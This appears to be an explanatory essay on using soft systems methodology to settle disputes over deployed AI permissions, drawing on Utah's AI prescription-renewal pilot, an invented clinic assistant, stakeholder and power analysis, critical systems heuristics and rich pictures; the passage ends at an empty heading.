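# Using soft systems methodology to decide what a deployed AI system may do

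## What soft systems methodology is, and what a deployment permission is

Soft systems methodology (SSM) is an organised way for people who see a situation differently to discuss it, learn how the others see it, and agree on some action to improve it. The British management scientist Peter Checkland (1930–2026) developed it with colleagues at Lancaster University from 1969 onwards, and people have since used it in small firms, large corporations and Britain's National Health Service. Checkland did not design it for artificial intelligence, but disputes about what a deployed AI system may do, such as whether a medical chatbot may renew a prescription that no doctor has looked at, look much like the disputes that gave rise to SSM.

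### From systems engineering to soft systems

Checkland came to Lancaster as a professor in 1969 after a career at the chemicals company ICI, according to Lancaster University's *Honorary fellowship for Peter Checkland* (2013). Gwilym Jenkins had founded the systems department there a few years earlier, the first in a British university. Checkland (2000), in *Soft Systems Methodology*, recalls that Jenkins refused to call it a department of systems analysis because he thought one should go beyond analysis and build something. Jenkins sent his staff into outside organisations to help with real management problems and use the experience as research material, which social scientists call action research.

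The staff took systems engineering with them. Engineers at the Bell Telephone Company had developed this method from their own projects. The engineer names the system, defines its objectives, and then uses a set of techniques to design the system to meet them. The method suits a chemical plant whose owners want more output. Jenkins expected his staff to build up knowledge of production, distribution, purchasing and other systems, which managers could then use to design better ones.

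The researchers kept getting stuck at the start, because the people they were helping could not say what the system was or what its objectives were. Checkland came to think that this difficulty was usually why people had called the situation a problem. He gives the European Community's farm policy as an example. The Community's founding treaty set three equally important objectives for it: raise the productivity of farming, protect jobs in farming, and serve the consumer. Progress on any one hinders the other two. The three could be restated as a single objective, a politically acceptable balance, but an engineer could not design anything from that.

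His other example is his own mistake. A director of the British Aircraft Corporation asked the Lancaster team how to improve the project to build Concorde, the supersonic airliner. Checkland and a colleague modelled "a system to carry out the project". The team answered the engineering question competently, but it did not occur to them that the project could be anything but an engineering one. Britain was then trying to join the European Common Market, and President de Gaulle of France had made the aircraft a test of British sincerity. Checkland later judged that a model of Concorde as a political project would have been at least as defensible, and perhaps more useful.

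The distinction between "hard" and "soft" systems thinking came out of such experiences. In the hard stance, the world contains systems, and an expert can re-engineer those that work badly. In the soft stance, the world is complicated and people dispute what is going on in it, so the word "system" applies to the organised process of inquiring into it. Checkland defines the difference only by where one applies the word "system", though he accepts the common explanation that hard methods are for technical problems and soft ones for messy human problems. The distinction affects how one reads a diagram. If someone in the hard stance draws "the prescription-renewal system" of a clinic, the drawing describes the clinic and is right or wrong. Someone in the soft stance is setting out one idea of what renewals are for, so that everyone can ask how far the clinic resembles it and whether they would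 like it to. Brian Wilson, a control engineer in the same programme at Lancaster, stayed closer to engineering in his own version of SSM.

The soft stance rests on the idea of a worldview, which Checkland calls a *Weltanschauung*. A worldview is the set of assumptions, usually unexamined, that make a person see and judge a situation as they do. *Soft Systems Methodology* (Checkland and Poulter, 2010) illustrates this with a prison, which one person sees as a place of punishment and another as a place of rehabilitation. The two could agree on every figure the governor publishes and still disagree about whether the prison is doing well, because they judge it by different standards. Checkland and Poulter describe worldviews as fairly stable, though a dramatic event can change one quickly.

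An SSM study consists of four activities. The participants find out about the situation, including its culture and who holds power in it. They build several models of purposeful activity, each of which follows strictly from one declared worldview (for example, one model treats a prison purely as a punishment system and another purely as a rehabilitation system). They use these models to ask questions about what happens now, and look for changes that are desirable in light of the models and feasible for these particular people, given their history and politics. Then they define the action to take, or take it. Checkland and Poulter call this a learning cycle, because action changes the situation and the inquiry can begin again. They warn against treating it as a sequence of steps, because a question that comes up while debating changes often sends people back to find out more or build another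 model.

SSM's stated aim is to reach an accommodation, a version of the situation that people with different worldviews can live with even though they still disagree. Much of the secondary literature instead takes the aim to be consensus, or agreement on the same view. Checkland and Poulter regard consensus as a rare special case of accommodation that mostly occurs where nobody feels strongly.

### The parts of a permission

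A permission is a rule stating which action an AI system may take, for whom, under what conditions, with what oversight, and who can withdraw the permission. "The assistant may renew prescriptions" specifies only the action, so it covers a child's prescription as well as an adult's, and morphine as well as a blood-pressure tablet. It also leaves open who would notice a mistake and who could switch the assistant off.

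Utah has written a permission with all five parts. In January 2026 a chatbot made by the company Doctronic began renewing prescriptions for people in the state, under a programme that lets officials waive certain laws so companies can test AI products. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

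| Part | What the Utah agreement provides |
| --- | --- |
| Action | Renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. No new prescriptions and no changes to treatment. |
| Persons | Utah residents who have proved their identity and consented to take part. |
| Conditions | The drug is on an agreed list, which excludes controlled substances. The AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health, and passes complex or contradictory cases to a physician. |
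| Oversight | For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews each one afterwards. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals every month. |
| Authority to withdraw | The state office or the company may end the agreement at any time, for any reason. |

This is fairly careful drafting, but it did not prevent a dispute. On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately, in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that without one a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected that they had learned of the programme only after it went live. The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of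 Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a physician was still checking every renewal, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported that none of the five people overseeing the programme was a doctor, and that an open question was whether doctors should be able to veto it. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, urged the board to press for stronger safeguards.

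Evidence can help with the part of this disagreement that is about facts. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, according to *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page on the pilot. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with those recommendations 91% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. These figures are weak evidence because the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, but the state has since started an independent evaluation.

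Better figures would probably not end the argument, because the two sides disagree about what kind of act a renewal is. The company and the state describe it as routine, guideline-based work, mostly administrative, while the board describes it as clinical decision-making. Physicians did not at first approve 9% of recommended renewals. People who think of renewals as paperwork will see an error rate, tolerable if the errors are mild, while those who think of them as medical decisions will see cases where a doctor wanted to know more before signing. In the programme's last phase, most of those prescriptions would go out with no doctor asking. This is the same sort of disagreement as the one over the prison, and the permission can be complete in all five parts without resolving it.

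### Three tests of a usable specification

A specification is a written set of permissions precise enough for engineers to build from and for others to test and audit. If a group reaches an accommodation about an AI system, someone has to turn it into a specification, and wording that everyone could accept may be too vague to use. Three tests can show whether the wording is precise enough.

Two competent people who were not at the meetings should reach the same answer when they apply the rule to the same case. Utah's exclusion of controlled substances passes this test because the law lists them. The agreement also limits the number of renewals for each drug according to the accepted standard of care, and two pharmacists could easily arrive at different numbers unless someone writes the numbers down. When a rule depends on clinical judgement, perfect agreement is too much to ask, and a fair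 standard is how often two doctors would apply the rule alike. In slides on the pilot's early data, the State of Utah reported that clinicians agreed with the AI's recommendations as often as they agreed with each other, which also means that clinicians do not always agree.

**Compliance can be checked.** An outsider should be able to tell from the records whether the AI system kept to the rule. Doctronic must log every decision point and send the state monthly counts of renewals accepted and denied, and the rate at which physicians agreed. An auditor could find out if the company stopped the advance reviews after 200 patients. The same agreement also requires an effective plan to minimise "both identified and unknown risks", but it is hard to see how an auditor could tell whether the company had minimised the unknown ones.

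**Its reasons can be traced to the people who gave them.** For each clause, a reader should be able to find out who asked for it and what worried them. Of the three tests, only this one has a direct precedent in SSM. Checkland and Poulter ask that action research be "recoverable", meaning that researchers declare their framework in advance so that outsiders can follow what they did and how they reached their conclusions. They admit that this is a weaker requirement than the repeatability expected of a laboratory experiment, but defend it because no human situation happens twice. The reasons for a permission matter most when somebody wants to change it. The state's reply to the licensing board mentions a large number of safeguards that reviewers proposed before launch, many of which went into the pilot, but does not identify who proposed any of them. The agreement sets the first phase at 250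 patients without giving a reason for that number. An official who later wanted to change it to 100 or 1,000 could not tell which concern the change might reopen.

### The clinic assistant

The clinic and its assistant are invented so that we can follow one dispute through every stage of the method.

A general practice uses an AI assistant that answers patients' messages at all hours, reads their medical records, books appointments and drafts letters for staff to sign. Nobody is proposing to remove it. The dispute is about three further things that it might do and at present does not:

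1. **Renewing routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one.** At present the assistant prepares the renewal and a doctor signs it, sometimes days later.
2. **Alerting a relative or an emergency service without the patient's consent**, when a patient's messages suggest that someone is in danger. At present the assistant gives the patient an emergency number and flags the conversation for staff, who may not see it until morning.
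3. **Helping a patient prepare an assisted-dying request.** The clinic is in a place where assisted dying is lawful for patients who meet certain conditions. At present the assistant tells anyone who raises the subject to speak to a doctor, and does nothing more.

There are four parties. The clinic manager bought the assistant, is responsible for the budget and waiting times, and would like the doctors to stop handling renewals. The doctors are professionally responsible for what the clinic prescribes, and most of them want to keep signing the prescriptions. The patients' group speaks for people registered at the clinic, many of whom have long-term illnesses. They are tired of waiting for repeat prescriptions, but they are divided about the alerts. Some want to know that help would come, while others would stop confiding in the assistant if it could report them. The disability-rights group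 is an outside organisation, some of whose members are patients at the clinic. It has no settled view on renewals but opposes the third permission outright, because it fears that disabled people will find it easier to get help with asking to die than to get the care that would make them want to live.

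## Choosing who takes part and finding out who holds power

Somebody decided that the clinic's dispute has four parties. Another person might have added the company that supplies the assistant, or the receptionists who find the flagged conversations in the morning, and the argument would have gone differently. People who use SSM begin a study by asking who is in it, what culture those people work in, and what power they hold. Checkland numbered these inquiries Analyses One, Two and Three.

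### Analysis One: client, practitioner and issue owners

In Analysis One, the practitioner works out who fills three roles. The client is the person or group who caused the study to happen. The practitioner is whoever conducts it (here the word never means a doctor). The issue owners are the people the practitioner chooses to list because the situation or the study's outcome concerns or affects them. Checkland and Poulter speak of roles because one person can hold several. A headteacher who studies a dispute over meals at her own school is the client, the practitioner and one of the issue owners.

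People can own an issue without knowing it. Checkland describes work for a community centre in a run-down part of Liverpool, where the team listed the city's Social Services Department as a possible owner although nobody in the department yet saw its relationship with the centre as an issue. Bryant had suggested that people must be aware of a problem to own it, but Checkland rejected this as a needless constraint. Checkland's view seems right for AI deployments, because some of the clinic's patients do not know that an assistant reads their records. Requiring awareness would leave the people with the least information off the list.

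The list of issue owners should include the client and others. Checkland and Poulter contrast their approach with one described by a senior manager at the RAND Corporation, the American research organisation whose "systems analysis" was a leading form of hard systems thinking. The manager said that a RAND analyst serves a decision-taker, who must be "a legitimate holder of power". In SSM's terms, that makes the client the only issue owner. Checkland and Poulter object that different worldviews enter a study through the list, so a practitioner who lists only one issue owner has little to learn from. They also object that this makes the practitioner "only a servant to the legitimately powerful".

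RAND's position has some merit because a legitimate decision-taker can act on the advice and has to answer for the results, whereas nobody elected the practitioner who draws up the list. If the clinic's assistant harms a patient, the manager may lose their job, but members of the disability-rights group will not lose theirs. This is a good reason to leave the final decision with someone accountable, but it doesn't justify asking only that person what the problem is.

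Checkland and Poulter also advise practitioners to take the client's hopes seriously and keep the client informed, so that the outcome does not come as a shock. The study's ambition should match the time and people available. Practitioners may also list themselves as issue owners and use SSM to plan the study itself, in which case their first models may be of how to carry it out.

### Analyses Two and Three: culture and power

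A sensible change can still fail because the people concerned would not accept it. Checkland and Poulter complain that management science concentrates on the logic of a situation, although custom and emotion account for much of what people do. In Analysis Two, the practitioner therefore records the group's roles, norms and values. Roles are social positions, including informal ones such as the "licensed jester", who gets away with saying what others would suppress. Norms are the behaviour people expect of someone in a role. Values are the standards by which they judge that behaviour, and practitioners can learn a lot about them from gossip. Roles, norms and values keep changing one another. For example, a doctor who becomes a partner in the practice starts to see it differently, and how they do the job affects what colleagues expect of the next partner.

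After every interview, meeting, document or drink in the pub, the practitioner considers whether they learned anything about roles, norms or values, and records it in a file with the date. They keep a second file in the same way for Analysis Three, which covers politics.

Checkland and Poulter take their idea of politics from Aristotle. People who live together always pursue different interests, so a group that is to last needs an arrangement of power that keeps those differences from breaking it up. Checkland relies on the fact that anyone who joins a group soon learns what it takes to get things done there, or to stop them, so the practitioner does not need a theory of what power is. To get people talking about power, the practitioner asks which "commodities" carry it in the group, meaning things that a person can possess and use. Common ones are a senior post, a seat on a committee, a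 reputation for expertise, personal charm and information that others lack, but even the job of writing the minutes can be one. The practitioner then asks how people obtain each commodity, use it, defend it, pass it on and give it up.

Some commodities of power are specific to one organization. Two managers at a consultancy began to disagree during a joint interview, and one dismissed the other as an "NKT". In the company's private language, KTs were partners who "knew Tom", its charismatic founder, who had died, and NKTs had joined too late to know him. The practitioners had not known about this hierarchy. They concluded that only changes the KTs supported were likely to be feasible.

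The idea of commodities came from Stowell's research in a light engineering company and an educational publisher, which he reported in 1989. He wanted a practical way for people to discuss openly what they otherwise mentioned only in office jokes.

At the clinic, the manager asked for the study and pays an outside practitioner to run it. After a first round of conversations, the practitioner's files might come to this:

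| Party | Analysis One | Analysis Two: roles, norms and values | Analysis Three: commodities and their use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic manager | Client and issue owner | Staff expect quick decisions and judge the manager by waiting times and the budget. | Signs the supplier's contract, pays the practitioner and calls the meetings. All of this comes with the post. |
| Doctors | Issue owners | Colleagues expect them to check what they sign and think badly of those who do not. | Legal authority to prescribe. They can block renewals by refusing responsibility for them. |
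| Patients' group | Issue owner | Staff expect it to be constructive. Members value spokespeople who remember the sickest patients. | First-hand accounts of missed medicines, and a seat at meetings that the manager granted and could take away. |
| Disability-rights group | Issue owner | Others expect it to object. Its members would think badly of a spokesperson who bargained over assisted dying. | Public credibility and contacts in the press, built up over years of campaigning. |
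| AI supplier | Issue owner | The clinic expects it to fix faults. The company judges its own staff by sales and contract renewals. | Knowledge of how the assistant works, access to its logs, and the ability to change it with an update. |
| People who cannot attend: the very ill, patients in crisis, relatives who would receive alerts | Issue owners | They have no formal role. Staff tend to think well of patients who cause little trouble. | Very little. They know what an alert would do in their own homes, but nobody has asked them. |
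| Practitioner | Practitioner | Everyone expects neutrality. | Chooses the list of issue owners and writes the notes. |

The supplier was not one of the original four parties, but if it released an update, a rule agreed by the others could stop working overnight. The doctors hold the strongest position on renewals, because the manager cannot take away the source of their power and because they will continue to sign renewals if the talks fail. The patients' group has good evidence but attends by invitation.

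These files also help readers trace each clause of the specification to the people who asked for it, which is one test of whether the specification is usable. But a note that patients are afraid to offend their doctors may end the conversation if the doctors read it. The practitioner could reasonably show everyone the list of issue owners, with a reason for each name, and keep the political notes private. Later readers would then know who was heard, but would know less about why some people said so little.

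### The charge that SSM neglects power

Early critics of SSM objected that soft systems thinkers too readily assumed that everyone is willing and able to enter a free and fair dialogue. Smith and Midgley, in *Accommodation and critique*, trace this objection to Thomas and Lockett (1979), Jackson (1982) and Mingers (1984), among others. When people of different class or rank meet, privilege and coercion affect what they say, sometimes in ways that are hard to detect. Jackson and Mingers also complained that the soft approaches had no theory of power to correct for this. Without one, a practitioner may struggle to tell whether people accept an accommodation because they can live with it or because they are afraid to refuse it. The Venezuelan systems thinker Fuenmayor later pointed out that some participants may be able to damage the lives of others, so a practitioner cannot take open communication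 for granted even when nobody complains of coercion. He also argued that accommodation protects the status quo.

This could easily happen at the clinic, even if nobody is threatened. Suppose a woman with a long-term illness believes that her doctor signs repeat prescriptions without reading them. That is a strong argument for letting the assistant renew them, but she would have to make it in front of the doctor who decides on her next referral. A receptionist might know that flagged messages sometimes wait until noon, but not want to say so in front of the manager.

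In his 2000 retrospective, Checkland replies that people who call SSM "managerialist", "conservative" or "emancipatory" have confused methodology with method. He argues that a methodology is a set of principles and a method is how a particular user applies them in a particular situation, so only the method can be conservative or radical. He cites Atkinson, who examined three completed studies and found three ways of using SSM: one eclectic and centred on the problem, one in which consultants treated SSM as their own expertise and did not necessarily share it with clients, and one driven by a commitment to helping cooperatives.

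He also denies that Analyses Two and Three are less developed than the rest of SSM. He says they are simple so that a practitioner can keep them in mind throughout a study. He thinks commentators have described SSM badly, and counts nearly 20 errors in a textbook passage of under 200 words. That passage was not about power, so the errors he counts there do little to answer Jackson or Mingers.

The dates support Checkland more strongly. He first presented cultural and political analysis as a full stream of SSM in 1987, and Stowell's work on commodities followed in 1989. Before 1987, practitioners judged the politics of a situation informally. The critics of 1979 to 1984 were therefore writing about a version of SSM with a real gap, which its developers later tried to fill.

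The distinction between methodology and method, on the other hand, is too broad a defence of SSM. If it means that SSM can't be blamed when powerful people get their way, it also means that SSM can't be credited when weaker people are heard, and a clinic choosing a method wants to know which is more likely. On Checkland's account, the woman with the long-term illness depends for protection on the good judgement of a practitioner who works for the manager.

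Analysis Three does help with that judgement. A practitioner who has noted that patients depend on their doctors can interview patients separately, accept objections in writing, or let the patients' group correct the minutes. But the analysis does not require any of these measures, so the practitioner has to think of them. In the case of the KTs, the practitioners were probably right that only changes with the KTs' support could succeed, but this reasoning is dangerous because it lets an existing hierarchy limit what anybody proposes. At the clinic, a practitioner who reasoned this way would rule out renewals without a doctor's signature as infeasible before the patients had made their case.

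Checkland himself warns that Analysis Three calls for great tact, because people in many situations lack the confidence to discuss power openly. Power is presumably most unequal in those situations. So Analysis Three mostly provides a useful record of the problem and leaves the remedy to whoever runs the study.

Jackson came to think that practitioners should examine power earlier. Dwivedi and Midgley, in *Festschrift for Mike Jackson*, describe his 1988 proposal that they explore a study's remit with the people concerned, taking account of power relationships, before choosing any method. At the clinic, that would mean asking whether a debate around a table is a good idea at all when some participants depend on others for their medicine.

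### Critical systems heuristics

Werner Ulrich had already published a set of questions suited to such an examination, called critical systems heuristics, in 1983. The questions help to find out what the people behind a plan have taken into account and what they have left out, and Ulrich calls each of these choices a boundary judgement. In *Critical Systems Heuristics*, Ulrich and Reynolds (2020) start by observing that every proposal is partial in two senses: it reflects only some of the relevant considerations, and it serves some people better than others. They think people often talk past each other because they have drawn their boundaries in different places without noticing.

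There are twelve questions, three for each of four things that a plan depends on. Slightly reworded, they are:

| Source | Who? | What is at stake? | What makes it difficult? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motivation | 1. Who is meant to benefit? | 2. What is the purpose? | 3. What counts as success? |
| Control | 4. Who controls the conditions for success? | 5. Which conditions do they control? | 6. Which conditions are outside their control? |
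| Knowledge | 7. Who provides knowledge and skills? | 8. Which knowledge and skills are relevant? | 9. What do people accept as assurance that it will work? |
| Legitimacy | 10. Who speaks for people whom the plan harms and who have no part in it? | 11. What chance do those people have to express their interests and escape the planners' worldview? | 12. What room is there to reconcile different worldviews? |

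The user answers every question twice, once for what *is* the case and once for what *ought* to be. "Who is meant to benefit?" becomes "Who benefits under the present plan?" and "Who ought to benefit?" Where the two answers differ, the user has a specific criticism of the plan. People who give different "ought" answers can at least see what they disagree about.

Questions 1 to 9 concern people involved in the plan as its intended beneficiaries, decision-makers or experts. Questions 10 to 12 concern people the plan affects who have no part in it. Ulrich and Reynolds took part in a project with one such group, the Makushi people of Guyana, whose lives are affected by land-use projects in which they have no direct role. A plan can fail such people even if planners consult widely. Reynolds used the questions to evaluate three projects in Botswana that were described as participatory, to find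 out whose interests had come first and whose had been pushed aside.

People outside a study can also use the questions on the people who run it, which is an advantage over Analysis Three. In *A Brief Introduction to Critical Systems Heuristics (CSH)*, Ulrich says he wants to strengthen the critical abilities of ordinary people as well as professionals and decision-makers. There is no fixed procedure to learn, and BetterEvaluation's *Critical system heuristics* explains that users vary the order and wording of the questions.

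Four of the questions are enough to change the discussion at the clinic.

On question 1, the clinic is currently the main beneficiary of the permission to renew prescriptions, because the manager proposed it to free the doctors' time. The patients' group would say the main beneficiaries should be people who run out of tablets while a renewal waits for a signature. Both sides could support the permission but want different versions of it. If the clinic measures success in doctors' hours, it can leave out patients with complicated prescriptions, who may wait longest.

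Question 4 is who controls the conditions for success. For all three permissions, the supplier is partly in control because it can change what the assistant does. The clinic ought to have that control, since it is responsible for the patients. It could get some of it through a contract requiring its written consent before an update changes a permitted action. The supplier would have to agree to this, so it has to be in the discussion.

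On question 9, the clinic's only assurance that the assistant would recognise an emergency is the supplier's own testing. Patients who worry about being reported would want evidence on false alarms as well as missed emergencies, from someone with no financial interest in the assistant.

Question 10 matters most for the alerts. Suppose a patient writes to the assistant at night that she is afraid of her husband, who is listed in her records as her next of kin. If the assistant alerts her next of kin, the message goes to him. She is unlikely to come to a meeting about the alerts, and the four original parties might not think of her. An adviser on domestic violence could speak for her, as what Ulrich calls a witness. The question is also awkward for the disability-rights group, which speaks for people who fear pressure to die. Nobody at the clinic's meetings speaks for dying patients who want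 help with a request and are too ill to attend.

Ulrich does not think the questions can settle such disputes. Ulrich (2022) writes that they help people see their own boundary assumptions and those of others, but that choosing which assumptions should guide action is a matter of legitimacy, which he leaves to democratic decision-making. A clinic has no democratic body to make that choice. The manager signs the contract, the doctors can refuse to cooperate, and an adviser who speaks for an absent patient has no vote unless somebody grants one.

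Ulrich drew on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, from whom early critical systems thinkers took the hope that free and fair debate could overcome power. Smith and Midgley report that post-structuralist writers such as Michel Foucault objected that nobody can escape the effects of power, because earlier power relations settled what people now accept as true or right. Ulrich's questions do not depend much on who is right. If the answer to question 10 is "nobody", the practitioner has found an omission and can do something about it, even if a perfectly fair debate is impossible.

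### From one department to a whole hospital

Even a good list of issue owners goes out of date when a deployment grows. *Sociotechnical Misalignments in Hospital AI System Implementation* (Yeow et al., 2026) follows a chatbot at a Southeast Asian government hospital with about 2,000 beds. Staff used it on their phones to look up duty rosters, drug information and clinical guidelines. The researchers interviewed 16 people and read the minutes of 19 meetings.

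The hospital first tried the chatbot with emergency doctors in 2020 and 2021, and the trial went well. Finding someone on the roster took 5–10 seconds instead of two or three minutes. The hospital launched the chatbot for other departments in December 2023 and shut it down in February 2025.

For the wider launch, management bought 1,000 licences for about 6,000 staff. The project team gave them first to senior doctors, many of whom had no use for the chatbot because they could look things up on their office computers. Junior doctors, who spent the day walking around the hospital, had no access. When the team moved licences to them and to nurses, activations and queries rose fourfold. The project also needed each department to find someone to upload its information and keep it current. This meant extra work for no obvious benefit, and the team had no power to make departments take part.

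Other obstacles came from outside the team. After the launch, the external agency that managed the hospital's IT said it had to approve every further upload, and it could not keep up with the requests. In about July 2024 the hospital moved its rosters, which staff looked up more than anything else, to a new app. The chatbot could not connect to the app, partly for technical reasons and partly because it was not on a government list of approved web domains. Some departments had also started using a new system of shared folders. Management weighed the low use against the cost of licences, hosting and support, and ended the project.

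Yeow and colleagues analysed the case as a series of mismatches between the technology and the organisation, and did not use SSM, but much of what they found would fit in an Analysis Three file. Licences, departmental data and the agency's approval were all commodities, and the project team controlled only the licences. If a practitioner had asked before the launch who could stop the uploads, they might have found the agency's rule in time to plan for it. That might not have saved the chatbot, since rival systems were already taking over its functions. The case also covers only one hospital, and the tool was for staff rather than patients.

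The researchers interviewed twelve clinical users, three members of the project team and one representative of the supplier, but no patients and nobody from the IT agency. They acknowledge that another theory might have revealed the power relationships between managers and clinical staff.

The clinic could easily repeat the hospital's experience. Suppose it tries automatic renewals with two willing doctors, finds that they work, and extends them to everyone. The local pharmacy would then receive renewals at all hours, someone would have to keep the list of permitted drugs current, and the company that runs the clinic's medical records could cut off the assistant's access by changing its software. The table above includes none of these three, so the practitioner adds them to the list of issue owners. The practitioner also asks the manager to agree that nobody will widen a permission without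 first finding out who would have to do new work and who could stop it.

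## Drawing rich pictures of the disputed deployment

People who use SSM usually start drawing the situation while they are still finding out who is in it and what power they hold. The drawing, called a rich picture, informally shows the people, structures, processes, concerns and conflicts in the situation. It consists of stick figures, arrows, speech bubbles and as few words as possible, and nobody needs to draw well. People who disagree can point at the same picture while they talk.

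### What a rich picture shows

Checkland and Poulter want a rich picture to capture the main entities, structures and viewpoints, the current processes, the issues people already recognise, and any that might come up. Their example is a headteacher in her first term at a secondary school that has overspent its budget. The county's catering company provides the meals under a contract that comes up for renewal every year. One of its staff is leaving to set up her own firm and wants the school to hire her instead, which she suggests would save money. Some teachers agree, and others want no change. Some parents want healthier food as long as it costs no more, while the pupils like burgers and chips. The chairman of the governors, who runs a catering company himself, urges the head to take over the meals and make a profit for the school.

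The people and firms are entities, and the annual contract and the board of governors are structures. Serving meals and renewing the contract are processes. Everyone recognises the overspending as an issue. The chairman's own business could become an issue if he stood to gain from the decision, but nobody has raised it yet.

Checkland and Poulter drew this situation and argue, from experience rather than a test, that the drawing is more useful than the written account. Human situations are complicated mostly because of the relationships in them, and prose has to describe those one at a time. This situation has seven parties (the head, the county's company, its departing employee, the staff, the parents, the pupils and the governors), and so up to 21 relationships between pairs. On a single sheet, a reader can see at once that parents and pupils want different food, and that both depend on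 a contract that neither signs.

Before SSM practitioners drew rich pictures, they asked two long questions about how an organisation deploys its resources and how it monitors and controls them. Drawings replaced the questions, which Checkland and Poulter later thought were flawed because they assumed there was a system to manage. A practitioner who began at the clinic by asking how staff monitor the assistant would make the same mistake, and would probably not hear about the patient who has stopped confiding in the assistant.

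Once the practitioner has a drawing, they show it to the people concerned as a provisional view of the situation and ask what is wrong or missing. *Regarding Rich Pictures as Tools for Communication in Information Systems Development* (Bronte-Stewart, 1999) describes how a master's student, Bratsas, did this at the Greek port of Thessaloniki, developing the picture while interviewing the harbour master, customs officials and fork-lift drivers. The picture apparently helped people put their views into words. Such a picture is never finished, because the situation changes and people keep finding mistakes. At the clinic, the practitioner should date each version and note who asked for each change, so that a later reader can trace a concern to the person who raised it.

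### How many pictures, and who draws them

Checkland never laid down rules for drawing a rich picture. Other writers did, but Bronte-Stewart found that their advice conflicts. Some expect one picture of the whole organisation, while the management scientist Michael Pidd thought there might be several, from different viewpoints. Avison, Golder and Shah proposed software that would merge several pictures into one.

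The parties have to listen to one another to draw a single shared picture, and they all leave with the same one. The systems researcher Gillian Ragsdell thinks that drawing together can loosen a hierarchy while the session lasts. But Berg, in her doctoral thesis *Understanding Iconography* (2013), asks whether a group's picture is just a compromise in which some people accept what the majority decided. At the clinic, the woman who believes that her doctor signs prescriptions without reading them would have to draw this in front of the doctor.

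For parties as unequal as these, it seems better to start with separate pictures. Each party draws its own privately, then explains it to the others, who may ask questions but not alter it. They then draw a joint picture and mark where they still disagree, and the separate pictures stay on the wall beside it. This takes an extra meeting, and people who have spent an hour drawing their grievances may hold on to them more firmly. But if the parties draw together from the start, the weaker ones may leave something out and nobody else will know it is missing.

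Participants can draw the picture themselves, or an analyst can draw it from interviews. Interviews let the analyst include people who are too ill or too busy to attend, and people who hate drawing. There may be many who hate drawing, since in a study Berg carried out before her thesis, fewer than half of those who had agreed to take part drew a picture. But the analyst's guesses also get into the picture. Patching, one of the writers Bronte-Stewart reviews, warned that an assumption based on too little evidence gains credibility once it is in the drawing.

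Waring advised analysts to keep one version of a rich picture for themselves and make a "cleaned-up version" for people who might take offence. This is bad advice for a dispute, because the participants would be correcting a drawing that the analyst does not use. At the clinic, the parties should draw their own pictures. The practitioner should draw only for people who cannot come, such as very ill patients, and show each of them the result.

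### A common key of symbols

Some writers offer a standard set of symbols, such as crossed swords for conflict or a shark for competition. A key helps outsiders read the picture, and *Contemporary iconography for rich picture construction* (Berg and Pooley, 2013) argues that rich pictures need this kind of structure. Critics worry that people will leave out whatever has no symbol.

Berg tested the idea on a small scale. She collected 298 rich pictures and made a key from the 50 symbols that recurred most often. She gave it to 15 council employees who were drawing alone, and about 80% found it useful. She then asked two groups of four students to draw the same university scenario, and gave an early version of the key to only one group. The group with the key drew a clearer picture in which every symbol was connected to others, but left out ten elements of the scenario. The other group left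 out three, and its picture was messier and in places incomprehensible. With only two groups, the differences may have come from the students rather than the key.

*Rich pictures* (Berg and Pooley, 2013) compares drawings from two workshops held in early 2012, one at an Open University event on diagramming and one at Heriot-Watt University. Its preliminary finding is that certain icons and shapes turn up in rich pictures on any subject. Seven of the eight groups at the Open University accepted a key the researchers offered, which one participant compared to a cheat sheet, but they rarely copied from it.

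A key of symbols could be especially harmful in a dispute about AI. A standalone computer is among the most common symbols in the business pictures Berg collected. A patient who copied it would have drawn the assistant as a box on a desk, without having to think about what information it reads or where it sends that information. Free drawing with a few written labels seems better for the clinic.

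### How much the facilitator should direct

Simon Bell and Stephen Morse, who have run many such workshops, prefer to intervene very little. As Berg describes their approach, the researcher wears plain black clothes, sits by the wall and does not speak to the groups while they work. Other facilitators show examples, suggest where to start, or draw some of the picture themselves.

Berg (2015), in *Rich Picture*, compared three styles of facilitation and concluded that the facilitator's approach has a profound influence on how a group behaves and what it draws. The evidence is thin. Her thesis describes three workshops, apparently the ones behind the article, with six, six and eight people:

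| Workshop | Facilitation | Time to draw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project workshop, one group of six | Two joking facilitators who showed good and bad examples | 45 minutes |
| Conference session, two groups of three with 26 people watching | One more authoritative facilitator, who told them the picture itself was not important | 35 minutes |
| University lecture, two groups of four | A lecturer who told students the topic would be in their exam | 15 minutes |

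The people, setting, time and pens differed along with the style, so nobody can tell which difference mattered. Berg could get hold of only one picture afterwards, and she calls her comparison "perhaps more anecdotal than empirical". She was a participant in the first workshop, and after the facilitators mocked a bad example, she felt a need to please them by not drawing another. If the clinic's practitioner praised a sample picture full of safety warnings, the patients might well draw safety warnings too.

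Berg also tried a drawing warm-up with her own students. In 2011, two groups without a warm-up were slow to start and needed 35 minutes to finish their pictures. In 2012, 21 students in four groups first spent ten minutes copying simple faces and stick figures from her, then finished their pictures in 12 to 15 minutes. The pictures were not clearly better. The second class had different students and larger paper, so the warm-up may not explain all of the difference in speed, but it takes little time and might help people who say they can't draw.

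If a facilitator says nothing, the most confident person can take over. At the clinic, the practitioner should probably not influence what people draw but should insist that everyone gets a turn.

### How well other people can read a picture

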